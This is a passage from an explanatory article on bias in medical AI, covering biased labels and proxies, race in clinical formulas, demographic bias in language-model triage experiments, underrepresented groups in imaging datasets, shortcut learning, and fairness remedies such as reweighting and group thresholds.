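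The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and also found that Black patients had more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, by a total of 48,772. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

The problem extended beyond one product. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how well they predicted cost. In testimony to the US Senate, Obermeyer (2024) described "a family of poorly-designed AI algorithms" in both the public and private sectors.

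### Oxygen readings and skin tone

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and skin pigment absorbs some of that light. Ghassemi and Nsoesie (2022), in *In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?*, point out that the devices are less accurate in people with darker skin when oxygen is low, which is when accuracy matters most. They quote researchers who had tested oximeters for 20 years, mostly on light-skinned volunteers, and who thought manufacturers had probably calibrated most devices the same way.

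In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken at almost the same time from patients at the University of Michigan. When the oximeter read 92% to 96%, which would not usually cause alarm, the blood samples showed a true oxygen saturation below 88% in 11.7% of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients.

A reading of 94% goes into the record with no sign that the true value might be 87%. A model that uses it as an input will underestimate that patient's risk. The same reading can distort a label that depends on transfers to intensive care, as eCARTv5's does. If a falsely high reading makes staff less likely to transfer a patient, the model may learn from that case as an example of a stable patient.

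Collecting more records from Black patients would not recover the missing information, because the same devices would produce the new readings. However, if the label were an outcome such as death, a model given the patient's skin tone could learn that a reading of 94% indicates more risk in some people than in others. This is part of the argument for using race as an input.

### Race in kidney and lung formulas

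Kidney function is difficult to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product from muscle that the kidneys remove from the blood. An equation introduced in 2009 and widely used in the United States multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Its developers found that Black participants had higher creatinine, on average, than other participants with the same measured kidney function. A common explanation was that Black people have more muscle. Ghassemi and Nsoesie give this as an example of an unproven assumption about biology.

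The multiplier could change a diagnosis. Doctors usually diagnose chronic kidney disease when the estimate stays below 60 for at least three months. If a white patient's creatinine gave an estimate of 55, a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine would get 64. The white patient's record would show kidney disease, but the Black patient's might not. A model trained on those records would learn this as a real difference in the patients' health.

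A revised equation dropped race in 2021 but did not remove the error. The old equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function by about 4 units on average and was nearly right for everyone else. The new one underestimates it by about 4 units in Black patients and overestimates it by about 4 in others. An underestimate can lead to earlier referral to a specialist or a place on a transplant list, but it can also lead a doctor to prescribe too low a dose of a drug. If developers use data from both before and after 2021, some Black patients' kidney function will appear to drop suddenly when only the equation changed.

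Lung tests had a similar adjustment. A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out, and software compares the result with the value expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. Older equations set a lower expected value for Black people, so the same result could count as impaired in a white patient and normal in a Black patient. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended equations that do not use race.

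The physician James Diao and co-workers estimated in 2024 that the switch would increase the number of Black people in the United States classified as having one type of impairment by 141%, and reduce the number of white people with that classification by 69%. Yet the old and new equations predicted symptoms, new disease and death about equally well, so comparing their AUROCs would not have shown that the choice mattered.

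### Missed diagnoses

Unequal care enters a label most simply when a doctor misses a disease. If a woman has a heart attack and her doctor sends her home with a diagnosis of anxiety, her symptoms enter the training set as those of someone without heart disease. A model trained on enough cases like hers will learn to classify such symptoms in women as harmless.

Missing diagnoses also distort a model's inputs. Cross and colleagues describe an algorithm that assigns emergency beds partly by checking whether a patient's record contains a code for heart failure. The code may be missing because the patient does not have heart failure, or because another hospital recorded the diagnosis in a different system. The algorithm treats both patients as healthy. Poorer patients receive fewer diagnostic tests and are more likely to use several hospitals, so the error affects them more often.

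Even routine judgements in the record can be unequal. When people arrive at a US emergency department, a nurse usually assigns them one of five levels of urgency. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes a 2023 audit in which researchers at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health provider, compared these levels with what each patient turned out to need. Across 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments, nurses rated 3.3% of patients as less urgent than they were. They made this mistake about 19% more often with Black patients than with white patients.

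With an overall rate of 3.3%, that is a difference of roughly 0.6 percentage points. This is small for any one patient, but a model trained to reproduce the nurses' ratings would apply it to everyone. The audit may also have missed some errors, since researchers have to infer what a patient needed largely from what staff did. If staff overlooked someone for the whole visit, that person would appear in the record to have needed very little.

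A difference in diagnosis rates between groups does not by itself show that doctors are missing cases. Melanoma, for example, is more common in white people than in Black people, so equal rates of diagnosis would suggest a problem. In *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, Perets, Stagno and colleagues (2024) reviewed 116 studies and excluded 45 others because they showed a difference between groups without showing bias. The same caution applies to models. In *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*, Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022) note that the sensitivity of chest X-ray systems differs by sex, age, race and type of insurance. Faulty labels could cause such differences, but so could scarce data from some groups.

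### Should race be an input?

Leaving race out of a model does not prevent historical bias. The care management algorithm didn't use race, but its scores were still biased. Ghassemi and Nsoesie give another example, a model that predicted which patients would miss an appointment. Removing personal details did not make it fair, because it still used each patient's history of missed appointments, and people who cannot afford transport or child care miss more appointments.

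The case against including race in clinical formulas is that race is a social classification, and an average difference between racial groups may come from poverty, worse care or a badly designed study. If a formula includes that difference, doctors will keep applying it after its cause has changed, and to people it never described. Ghassemi and Nsoesie report that an algorithm for osteoporosis care could not produce any recommendations for Patricia Williams, a legal scholar whose hospital had recorded her as Black. When she changed her recorded race to white, the algorithm prompted for her family history and previous fractures. According to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race.

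This argument holds if a better measurement could supply everything race adds, or if the harm from using race outweighs the loss of accuracy. For the kidney equation, laboratories can test for cystatin C, a protein that depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Combining the two gives more accurate estimates without race. Cross and colleagues suggest replacing race with measures of deprivation in other tools. These are useful if deprivation causes the difference, but they would not correct a pulse oximeter.

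Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson made the case for including race in risk models in a 2024 study of colorectal cancer. Having a close relative with the disease raises a person's risk, so doctors use family history to decide whom to screen. But family history records are less reliable for Black patients, perhaps because their relatives had less access to diagnosis. In a large US cohort, family history predicted cancer less well for Black participants than for white ones, and a model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the predictions and put more Black participants in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening.

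In an invented example, two groups each contain 1,000 people. In each group, 200 people have an affected parent and a 10% risk of a disease, and the other 800 have a 2% risk. Records identify all 200 people with an affected parent in group A but only 100 in group B, so 900 people in group B appear to have no family history. Of those 900, 26 will develop the disease (10 of the 100 whose history is missing and 16 of the other 800), a risk of 2.9%. In group A, the risk among people with no recorded family history is 2.0%. A model that doesn't use group membership will estimate a risk of about 2.5% for everyone with no recorded family history. If the threshold for screening is 2.7%, that model will exclude all 900 of these people in group B, while a model that uses group membership will include them.

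The result depends on how well the records capture the disease. Suppose doctors diagnose every case in group A but only half of the cases in group B. The records will then show 13 cases among the 900 people instead of 26. A model that includes group membership as an input will estimate their risk at 1.4%, half the true figure. A model without that input will estimate it at 1.7%, which is also too low but slightly closer. Including group membership therefore helps when only the inputs are worse for one group, but can do harm when the labels are worse too.

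Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson's argument therefore holds only if the data record cancers about equally well in Black and white participants. That is more plausible for cancer, which usually becomes obvious eventually, than for depression or mild kidney disease. The gap in the quality of family histories must also be similar at every hospital that uses the model. If a hospital starts taking careful family histories from everyone, the adjustment will be too large.

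The two sides do not always disagree about individual tools. Someone can reject race in the kidney equation, where a blood test can work better, and still accept it in the colorectal model until the family histories improve. Runquist (2026) takes this approach in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, offering criteria for deciding when to keep race or ancestry in a model. Runquist also notes that the evidence is most extensive on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

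### Changing only the patient's identity

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn from collections of text, so developers don't choose a label such as cost, and there is no coefficient for race to inspect. Researchers test these models for bias by giving them the same case several times and changing only the description of the patient.

Mahmud Omar and co-workers published the largest such experiment in 2025, as *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*. They took 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real, and wrote 32 versions of each. One version did not mention the patient's identity, and the other 31 each identified the patient as a member of a particular group. Nine models produced more than 1.7 million answers. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described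 as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as doctors thought necessary. They also recommended more CT and MRI scans for patients described as high-income.

Hospitals are starting to use several models together, but this does not necessarily remove the effect. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes an October 2026 experiment by Xiaoyang Wang, Tianrui Wang and Christopher Yang. They built 20 teams from five language models and four discussion structures. The teams assessed 120 real emergency cases from a Boston hospital, in versions that described the patient as white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, or did not mention race. In 57 of 60 runs, the teams rated cases as more urgent when the patient was described as Black, and the other three runs showed no difference.

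The 57 runs show that the effect was consistent, but not that it was large, since a slight change in urgency counts the same as a big one. The direction of the effect is also surprising, because the Kaiser Permanente audit found that nurses were more likely to underestimate urgency in Black patients. A model that had simply copied nurses would have rated Black patients as less urgent, but these models rated them as more urgent. The models may have learned from their training text that Black patients tend to be sicker, or that doctors tend to neglect them, but the experiment does not show which. Rating a patient as more urgent is not harmless either, because moving one patient forward in a crowded emergency department makes someone else wait longer.

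These experiments also cannot show which answer is correct. A study at UT Southwestern Medical Center comes closer because it used the patients' later outcomes. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that the researchers paired real emergency patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, but only one patient in each pair later got worse. They asked language models whom to treat first, then changed a single detail in the record and asked again. Over 221,556 tests, one stigmatizing detail lowered the priority of some of the patients who were about to get worse. The study tests something slightly different from the other two, because the detail was a stigmatizing label and not simply a statement of the patient's race or sex.

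A test that changes one word may also underestimate the problem. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, make this point about experiments that change a patient's name. Real patients from different groups also differ in how they describe their symptoms, which hospital they attend and what earlier doctors wrote about them. A model's output could depend on all of these even if the word "Black" had no effect on it.

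### Better targets and their limits

Replacing a bad proxy, as the care management team did, is often the easiest remedy because developers can keep the same data and algorithm. But they still have to decide what the model is for. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the sickest patients will benefit most from extra care. If moderately ill patients benefit more, even a model that predicts illness perfectly will select the wrong people.

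Developers can also look for an outcome that does not depend on a doctor's earlier judgement. Pierson and co-workers did this for knee arthritis in 2021. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad on the standard scale that radiologists use. The team trained a neural network to predict each patient's reported pain, rather than the radiologist's score, from the X-ray. The standard score explained 9% of the difference in pain between Black patients and others, but the network's predictions explained 43%. The X-rays evidently contained signs of painful damage that the standard scale misses, and a network trained on the radiologists' scores would have missed them too.

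A third option is relabelling, in which experts review old cases and correct the labels. Cross and colleagues recommend labels based on a consensus of several experts. A consensus removes many individual mistakes, but not the ones that most doctors share. The experts can also use only the existing record. If nobody took a blood sample from a patient with chest pain, a panel reading the notes years later cannot know what the test would have shown.

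All three remedies therefore need the true outcome, which is often unrecorded. To find out how many heart attacks doctors miss, a hospital would have to test people its doctors had decided not to test. It could do this for a random sample, at some expense and with some risk to people who are probably healthy. Death records are more complete, but deaths can come years after a missed diagnosis and also depend on the treatment a person received.

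Developers who can't get better data can still calculate how much the missing cases might matter. Kusner and Loftus recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis for unmeasured causes. In the example at the start, the records showed a disease in 6% of the second group. If doctors found 60% of the cases, the true figure is 6% divided by 0.6, or 10%. But the records don't show what share of cases doctors found. If the developer can say only that it was probably between 50% and 80%, the true figure is probably between 7.5% and 12%. Even an exact figure would not identify the patients whose disease went undiagnosed, so the developer still could not correct their labels.

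Changing the care is sometimes more effective than changing the model. A clinic that can predict missed appointments might double-book the patients who are likely to miss them, which makes things worse for those who do turn up. The clinic could also ask why these patients miss appointments. Ghassemi and Nsoesie report that targeted help, such as transport, housing or child care, reduced missed appointments by an average of 9% across 12 clinics.

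## What happens when some patients are missing from the data?

People who cannot get to a clinic leave few records there, so a model trained on those records learns little about patients like them. This is representation bias, which can arise even if every record is accurate and every patient who reached the clinic received equal care.

### How patients go missing

Many patients are left out before anyone designs a model, because few hospitals release data that outside researchers can use. Research on chest X-rays relies heavily on two public collections, MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston and CheXpert from one at Stanford. *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis* describes both as heavily centred on the United States. Data from within the US are also concentrated in a few states. In 2020 Amit Kaushal, Russ Altman and Curtis Langlotz examined 56 studies that had trained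 deep learning models on US patients from known locations. Forty of the studies used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states contributed no patients.

Access to care and technology also determines who has a record. Mihan, Pandey and Van Spall (2024), in *Artificial intelligence bias in the prediction and detection of cardiovascular disease*, point out that people without broadband or digital devices are missing from the data those devices collect. Data from acute care overrepresent severe cases.

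Study rules exclude more people. A developer might leave out pregnant women, patients on dialysis or people who need an interpreter because their cases complicate the analysis. That can be reasonable in a study, but a hospital may later use the model on everyone. Requiring consent also leaves people out. UK Biobank, a health database that many developers use, invited about 9.2 million people and enrolled 5.5% of them. Those who joined were less likely to smoke or to live in a deprived area than other people of their age.

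Deleting incomplete records can shrink a group's share of the data, even if the group was well represented at the start. Suppose a developer uses ten variables and deletes every record that is missing any of them. Each variable is missing from 2% of most patients' records, but from 10% of records for patients who move between hospitals. If the gaps are independent, 82% of most patients' records remain, but only 35% of records for patients who move. If patients who move made up 10% of the original data, they would make up 4.5% of the training set.

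### Who is in the data

*Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* (Celi, Cellini and colleagues, 2022) examined which countries supplied the data for clinical AI papers from 2019. The team narrowed 30,576 PubMed results to 7,314 papers and read a random 600 of them. The country was clear in 505. The United States supplied 40.8% of these datasets, China 13.7%, the United Kingdom 6.7% and Germany 5.7%. India supplied five of the 505, and all of Africa supplied two.

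The exact shares are uncertain. Celi and colleagues labelled two random samples of 300 papers, and the US share was 48.8% in one and 32.7% in the other. They call the samples comparable and pool them, but chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand times. Perhaps the reviewers of the two samples applied different rules. Both samples still show rich countries with much larger shares than poorer ones.

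A 2025 review by Jed Keenan Obra and co-workers covered 690 clinical decision instruments, the scores and checklists that help doctors decide, for example, whether to scan a head injury. Most are simpler than AI models, but developers build them from the same kinds of data. In the studies behind these instruments, 73% of participants were white and 55% were male. North America had 52% of the research teams and Europe had 31%. Also, 28% of the instruments depended on following patients over time, which tends to lose people who move or cannot afford to return.

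A dataset that is 73% white would overrepresent white patients in Houston and underrepresent them in rural Norway. Whether that matters depends on whether the missing patients differ from the others in a way that affects the prediction, so these percentages alone do not show that a model will perform poorly for any group of patients.

### When does a small share harm a group?

Training adjusts a model to make its average error as small as possible. If a subgroup makes up 5% of the training set, the quantity that the algorithm minimizes is

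average error = 0.95 × (error in the majority) + 0.05 × (error in the subgroup)

so a small improvement for the majority can outweigh a large loss for the subgroup.

Suppose that, among patients in the data with a certain kind of chest discomfort, 95% belong to the majority and 5% to a subgroup. Of these patients, 10% of the majority and 30% of the subgroup are having a heart attack. A model that cannot distinguish the two groups must give them all the same risk. The value that minimizes the average squared error is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 30%, or 11%, which is one percentage point too high for the majority and 19 points too low for the subgroup. Training on ten times as many patients in the same proportions would only bring the model's estimate closer to 11%.

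If the true risk were 10% in both groups, the subgroup's small share of the data would do no harm, and the subgroup would benefit from what the model learned from the majority. The harm also disappears if the model has enough data, can distinguish the groups, and is flexible enough to estimate 10% for one and 30% for the other, despite the subgroup's 5% weight. But the subgroup's estimate then depends on its own members, who may be few.

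The number of patients with the disease also matters. A team led by Kun-Hsing Yu at Harvard found that AI models for diagnosing cancer from tissue samples sometimes did worse in one group even when the groups supplied similar numbers of samples. According to Healthcare in Europe, this may be because some cancers are more common in certain groups, which gave the models more cases from those groups to learn from.

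### Too few patients to tell

A model's failures are also harder to detect in a group with few patients. In a test set of 2,000 patients where 10% of every group has the disease, a subgroup that makes up 5% of the set has 100 members and 10 cases. If the model flags eight of those cases, its measured sensitivity in the subgroup is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 94%. The other 1,900 patients include 190 cases. If the model flags 152 of them, its measured sensitivity is also 80%, but the interval is narrower, at about 74% to 85%.

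The model could be much worse for the subgroup even though the two results look equal. If its true sensitivity in the subgroup were only 60%, it would still flag at least eight of ten cases about one time in six. Measuring the subgroup's sensitivity to within five percentage points would require about 250 cases, and therefore 2,500 subgroup members. With ordinary sampling, the test set would need 50,000 people to include that many. A developer can avoid needing such a large test set by choosing the proportion of each group in it. For example, *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) skewed sex and age in its training sets but used a balanced test set.

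Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, offer a way to check precision before training. Criteria for the total sample size ensure that a model works on average, but this method calculates how uncertain each person's predicted risk will be. The developer first lists the core predictors, including traits such as ethnicity that matter for fairness, and describes how they are distributed in the target population. The next step is a plausible equation linking them to risk, often from an earlier model. From these, software works out the average amount of information that one patient contributes, a matrix called **I**. For a patient with predictor values **x** and a training set of *n* patients,

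variance of the patient's logit risk = **x** **I**⁻¹ **x**ᵀ / *n*

The last step converts this variance into an interval around each person's risk and compares the intervals across groups. The intervals are wider for a rare group because only its own members provide information about how their risk differs from everyone else's.

The paper's example is a nine-parameter model of acute kidney injury. The usual criteria require at least 511 patients, and the available dataset had 795.

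| Ethnicity | Average width of the 95% interval | Average chance of misclassification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 13 points | 10% |
| Black | 24 points | 13% |
| Hispanic | 29 points | 16% |
| Asian | 35 points | 19% |

A patient is misclassified here when chance variation in the training sample puts them on the wrong side of the decision threshold. Narrowing the Asian patients' intervals to 13 points would take roughly seven times as much data if the mix of patients stayed the same, but recruiting more Asian patients specifically would require less data.

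The method measures only the uncertainty caused by sampling. In the chest discomfort example, a model that omits group membership could give a very narrow interval around 11% and still be wrong by 19 percentage points for the subgroup. This supports Riley and colleagues' advice to include such traits in the calculation even if they seem weak predictors.

### Chest X-rays

The best-known evidence of unequal performance is a 2021 study in which Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and co-workers trained neural networks on about 700,000 chest X-rays from three public collections. They examined how often the networks wrongly labelled patients with a disease as "no finding". Such patients may go home untreated. The networks made this mistake more often when patients were female, young, Black, Hispanic or insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes.

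*Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a newer type of model, which learns from images paired with text. The gaps were larger for combinations of traits, and Black women were among the groups with much higher rates of missed disease. The gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 was also wide. The younger group supplied 49,353 images and the older group 53,935, so a shortage of images from either group probably doesn't fully explain the gap.

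Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested what kind of error causes such gaps. A model may be worse at ranking sick patients above healthy ones in one group, which lowers that group's AUROC. Or it may rank both groups equally well but give one lower scores overall. Suppose healthy patients' scores average 0 and sick patients' scores average 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then 0.92, and a threshold of 1 flags 84% of the sick and 16% of the healthy. If every score in another group is half a point lower, its AUROC is the same, but the same threshold flags only 69% of the sick and 7% of the healthy.

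The team used 702,206 images of chests, skin and eyes to build 133 models from 13 public image encoders, which are pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. For the 117 chest X-ray models, the team compared racial groups separately at the Boston and Stanford hospitals. None of these models had a statistically significant racial difference in AUROC at either hospital. But false positive rates differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at one hospital, by a median of 12 false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 models at the other, by a median of 6. The group with the fewest false positives also tended to have the most missed disease.

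The pattern persisted in a further 299 models, for which the team pretrained its own encoders, including some on racially balanced data. Balancing the pretraining data therefore seems to be the wrong remedy for these gaps. AUROC did not differ significantly, but that does not prove that the ranking was equally good. The Stanford test set had only 515 Black patients, and some of the 13 findings are uncommon, so the analysis could have missed real differences.

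If a disease is rarer in one group, a well-calibrated model should give its members lower risk scores, and a separate threshold for them would mean treating people with the same risk differently. If the model is poorly calibrated and underestimates their risk, the developer should correct the scores. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining. Adjusting thresholds does not always require data on race. William Lotter reduced a racial gap in missed disease by setting separate thresholds for X-rays taken from the front and from the back.

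Researchers can test the effect of scarcity more directly by changing who is in the training set. In 2020 Agostina Larrazabal and co-workers trained networks on sets of chest X-rays that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% female. The networks performed worse on each sex when it was scarce in training. Even when a sex made up 25% of the training set, its average AUROC was significantly lower than with a balanced set. Balancing the set only slightly reduced performance for the other sex.

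Nina Weng and co-workers repeated this kind of experiment in 2023 and found that the balance of men and women in the training data explained only part of the performance gap. The relative performance for men and women differed greatly between two public datasets, whatever the training mix. The gaps remained when the team cropped out breast tissue, which they suspected might obscure women's lungs.

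### Skin images

Datasets of skin photographs are a clearer example of missing patients. Dermatologists often describe skin tone with the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very pale) to type VI (very dark). In 2022 David Wen and co-workers reviewed 21 public datasets containing 106,950 images of skin lesions. Only 2,436 images had a recorded skin type, and of those, ten were type V and one was type VI. Gesund.at's *KI erkennt nur, was sie kennt* (2026) describes a recent study that still found considerable gaps in dermatology image databases.

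Roxana Daneshjou and co-workers measured the effect in 2022 by testing three existing models on 656 images they had assembled from Stanford's clinics. Biopsies had confirmed the diagnoses, and the numbers of patients with light and dark skin were similar. One model, DeepDerm, flagged 69% of the malignant lesions on light skin (types I and II) but only 23% on dark skin (types V and VI). Each group had fewer than 50 malignant lesions, so both percentages are imprecise, but chance would almost never produce a difference this large.

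All three models also did much worse on these images overall than in their developers' own tests, partly because the set included uncommon diseases. The models' training data therefore lacked some diseases as well as some skin tones.

### Do foundation models help?

Foundation models are very large pretrained models that developers can adapt to many tasks. They might help groups with few patients in the data, because adapting them takes fewer labelled examples. In a 2024 study of cancer diagnosis from tissue images, larger foundation models partly reduced the differences between demographic groups, according to Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models*.

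Results for chest X-rays have been less encouraging. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes how Ben Glocker and co-workers tested a foundation model using CheXpert data. Compared with the average across groups, performance on "no finding" was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women, and performance on fluid around the lungs was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. In *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues (2025) compared foundation models with conventional networks on 243,331 X-rays and found gaps of similar size in both.

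In several newer studies, the largest gaps were between age groups. *A Fairness Audit of Medical Imaging Foundation Models* tested three models on scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The models missed 63% to 80% of cases in patients aged 18 to 40, compared with 31% to 41% in those aged 75 to 90. Two of the models had an AUROC of about 0.51 in the younger group, which means they ranked those patients hardly better than chance.

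*Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* directly tested whether the origin of pretraining data matters. It compared a model pretrained on 904,170 eye photographs from a London hospital with one pretrained on the same number from a diabetes programme in Shanghai. Both did well on images very different from their pretraining data. Performance varied with patients' age but hardly at all with sex or ethnicity. At least for eye photographs, pretraining on one country's patients did not much disadvantage other ethnic groups.

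Patients missing from the data may also share a type of scanner rather than a demographic trait. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) found that results on brain scans were broadly consistent across age, sex and race, but varied more between makes of scanner for two types of MRI. Most of the pretraining scans came from Siemens machines. The paper attributes these gaps to realistic variation in the data rather than to a failure of the model, but the model may still perform worse for patients whose hospital uses a different make of scanner.

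In *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology*, all the encoders showed similar, modest performance gaps by sex and age, which suggests that the shared datasets caused the gaps. Changing the data used to adapt and test a foundation model may therefore reduce such gaps more than changing the model itself.

### Race in images, and other hidden clues

An image model can use a patient's race even when race is left out of the data. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed that neural networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray with an AUROC above 0.9, which radiologists cannot do. The networks still succeeded when the researchers filtered the images until they looked almost blank to a person. Networks can also infer race from other kinds of medical image, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*.

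It is less clear whether a model's ability to detect demographic traits causes unequal results. Yuzhe Yang and co-workers reported in 2024 that the more easily they could recover these traits from an image model, the larger its performance gaps between groups tended to be. Gupta, Stanley and De Sousa Ribeiro (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, found no such relationship. They adapted a chest X-ray encoder in several ways, and the early layers of the network held the least information about race but produced the largest gaps. Although they tested only one encoder, their result shows that a model can contain little information about race and still perform unequally, so removing that information might not reduce the gaps.

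Models also learn from clues unrelated to patients' bodies, an error called shortcut learning. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of skin images from a cancer clinic and a general clinic. The cancer clinic used a different camera, and its staff often placed a ruler beside the lesion. A model can learn to associate rulers and camera quality with cancer, and it will then make mistakes on photographs that patients take at home.

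Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed G-AUDIT, a tool that looks for such clues before anyone trains a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) describes how the tool scores every recorded attribute of a dataset, such as sex, camera or year, on two scales. Utility is how much information the attribute gives about the label. Detectability is how easily an algorithm can recover it from the image or text. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut. If 80% of images with rulers show cancer and rulers are easy to see, the tool will rank rulers as a high risk. Its forerunner, *Data AUDIT* (2023), identified almost imperceptible artefacts that had led to bias in tests with hundreds of trained models.

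The highest-ranked attributes are sometimes ones that developers don't check. In one set of images, G-AUDIT rated image height, image width and year of collection as the highest risks. In medical notes, it rated the writer's clinical specialty as a higher risk than the patient's sex or race for several tasks. But G-AUDIT can rank only attributes that someone recorded, and a high rank shows that a model could use an attribute as a shortcut, not that it will. The tool is also poor at detecting missing groups. If a dataset contains no patients with dark skin, skin tone varies too little to provide information about the label, so its utility will be close to zero.

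### Collecting more data and changing the weights

The most direct remedy is to collect data from the missing group. In the skin study, two of the existing models had a gap between light and dark skin even after training on tens of thousands of images. The gap closed when Daneshjou's team trained them further on a few hundred diverse images of its own.

Targeted collection has to include small subgroups at more than their share of the population. Even a representative sample of 2,000 patients includes only 100 members of a subgroup that makes up 5% of the population, and those 100 carry only 5% of the weight. Collection is also slow and expensive, and new records help little if they contain the same faulty labels as the old ones.

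Reweighting counts errors on an underrepresented subgroup more heavily, and it needs no new patients. If the subgroup is 5% of the data, counting each member's error 19 times gives the subgroup as much influence on training as everyone else combined. Oversampling does much the same by repeating the subgroup's records. In the chest discomfort example, where both groups get the same estimate, equal influence moves that estimate from 11% to 20%. The subgroup's error falls from 19 points to 10, but the majority's rises from one point to 10. The model would have to distinguish the groups to be right for both.

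Reweighting also makes the results less stable, because the model now depends heavily on the 100 people in the subgroup. By a standard formula, 2,000 patients weighted this way provide about as much information as 380 unweighted ones on any pattern that both groups share. Copying the subgroup's records does not add new patients to it.

Tests of these methods have given mixed results. Mihan and colleagues describe a study of 109,490 patients in Tennessee where models that predicted heart disease missed more cases in women than in men. Resampling the data to equalize group sizes made no significant difference. Resampling to equalize the share of patients with heart disease narrowed the gap between the sexes but not the gap between races, and it made the models less accurate. Balancing worked better in a Belgian study that used 173,537 heart tracings to detect an irregular heartbeat. Patients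 with the condition were mostly older, so a model could use age as a shortcut to the diagnosis. After the researchers matched patients with and without the condition by age and sex, the model performed consistently across test sets.

### Training for the worst-off group

Another approach trains the algorithm to minimize the error of whichever group currently has the largest error, instead of the average error, by shifting weight toward that group as it learns. The corresponding standard, which *CARES* (2024) calls max-min fairness, measures a model by its performance in its worst-served group. This training method avoids the need to choose weights in advance, but it has two weaknesses. A large model can memorize a small group's training records, so that the group no longer appears badly served, and still fail on new patients from that group. And if one group's disease is harder to predict,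 the algorithm may lose a lot of accuracy in other groups for very little gain in that one.

In 2022 Haoran Zhang and colleagues compared nine methods of making chest X-ray models fairer. Methods that aimed to help the worst-off group did no better than balancing the data. Methods that made performance more equal across groups did so by making it worse for every group.

Levelling down means achieving equality by making results worse for the better-served group. Suppose that a disease affects 950 majority patients and 50 subgroup patients, and that a model's sensitivity is 90% in the majority and 70% in the subgroup. The model misses 95 majority cases and 15 subgroup cases, 110 in total. If the developer closes the gap by lowering the majority's sensitivity to 70%, the model misses 300 cases, and nobody in the subgroup is better off. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued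 in 2023 that fairness methods should instead set a minimum standard and improve results for the groups that fall below it.

The case for equality is stronger when patients compete for something scarce. If a care programme has 100 places, a fairer model can help one group only by giving fewer places to another. Diagnosing one patient correctly does not usually prevent another from being diagnosed correctly, so there is much less reason to accept levelling down in a diagnostic model.

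A training method from 2026, CMAC-MMD, may avoid the problem. Yupeng Zhang and co-workers designed it to make a model's diagnostic certainty similar across subgroups, including combinations such as older women. It uses demographic data in training but doesn't need any from the clinic. Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026) reports that for skin lesions, the gap in sensitivity between subgroups fell from 50 points to 26, and AUROC rose from 0.94 to 0.97. For glaucoma, an eye disease, the gap fell from 41 points to 31, and AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.72.

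A higher overall AUROC is encouraging, but it mostly reflects the majority group and cannot show that every subgroup gained. Comparing each subgroup's sensitivity before and after would show whether it did. Some of the original gap may also be due to chance. Lotfinia and colleagues note that the measured difference between the best and worst groups is above zero even when a model serves all groups equally well, and that small subgroups make it larger. The skin result also does not address the problem that Daneshjou's team found, because the training images, from the HAM10000 collection, come with patients' age and sex but not their skin tone.

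*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports an even larger improvement from FAIR-Path, the method that Yu's team developed for tissue images. In its best result, FAIR-Path reduced differences between groups by 88.5%.

### Gains that vanish at a new hospital

A correction that works on one hospital's patients may fail on another's. Yang's team evaluated X-ray, skin and eye imaging models that researchers had corrected for unequal performance between groups. The corrections worked on new patients from the original source, but the models were not consistently fair on other datasets. Hospitals differ in their scanners, mix of patients and rates of disease. A correction that raises one group's scores to offset an error caused by local equipment may create a new error where the equipment is different.

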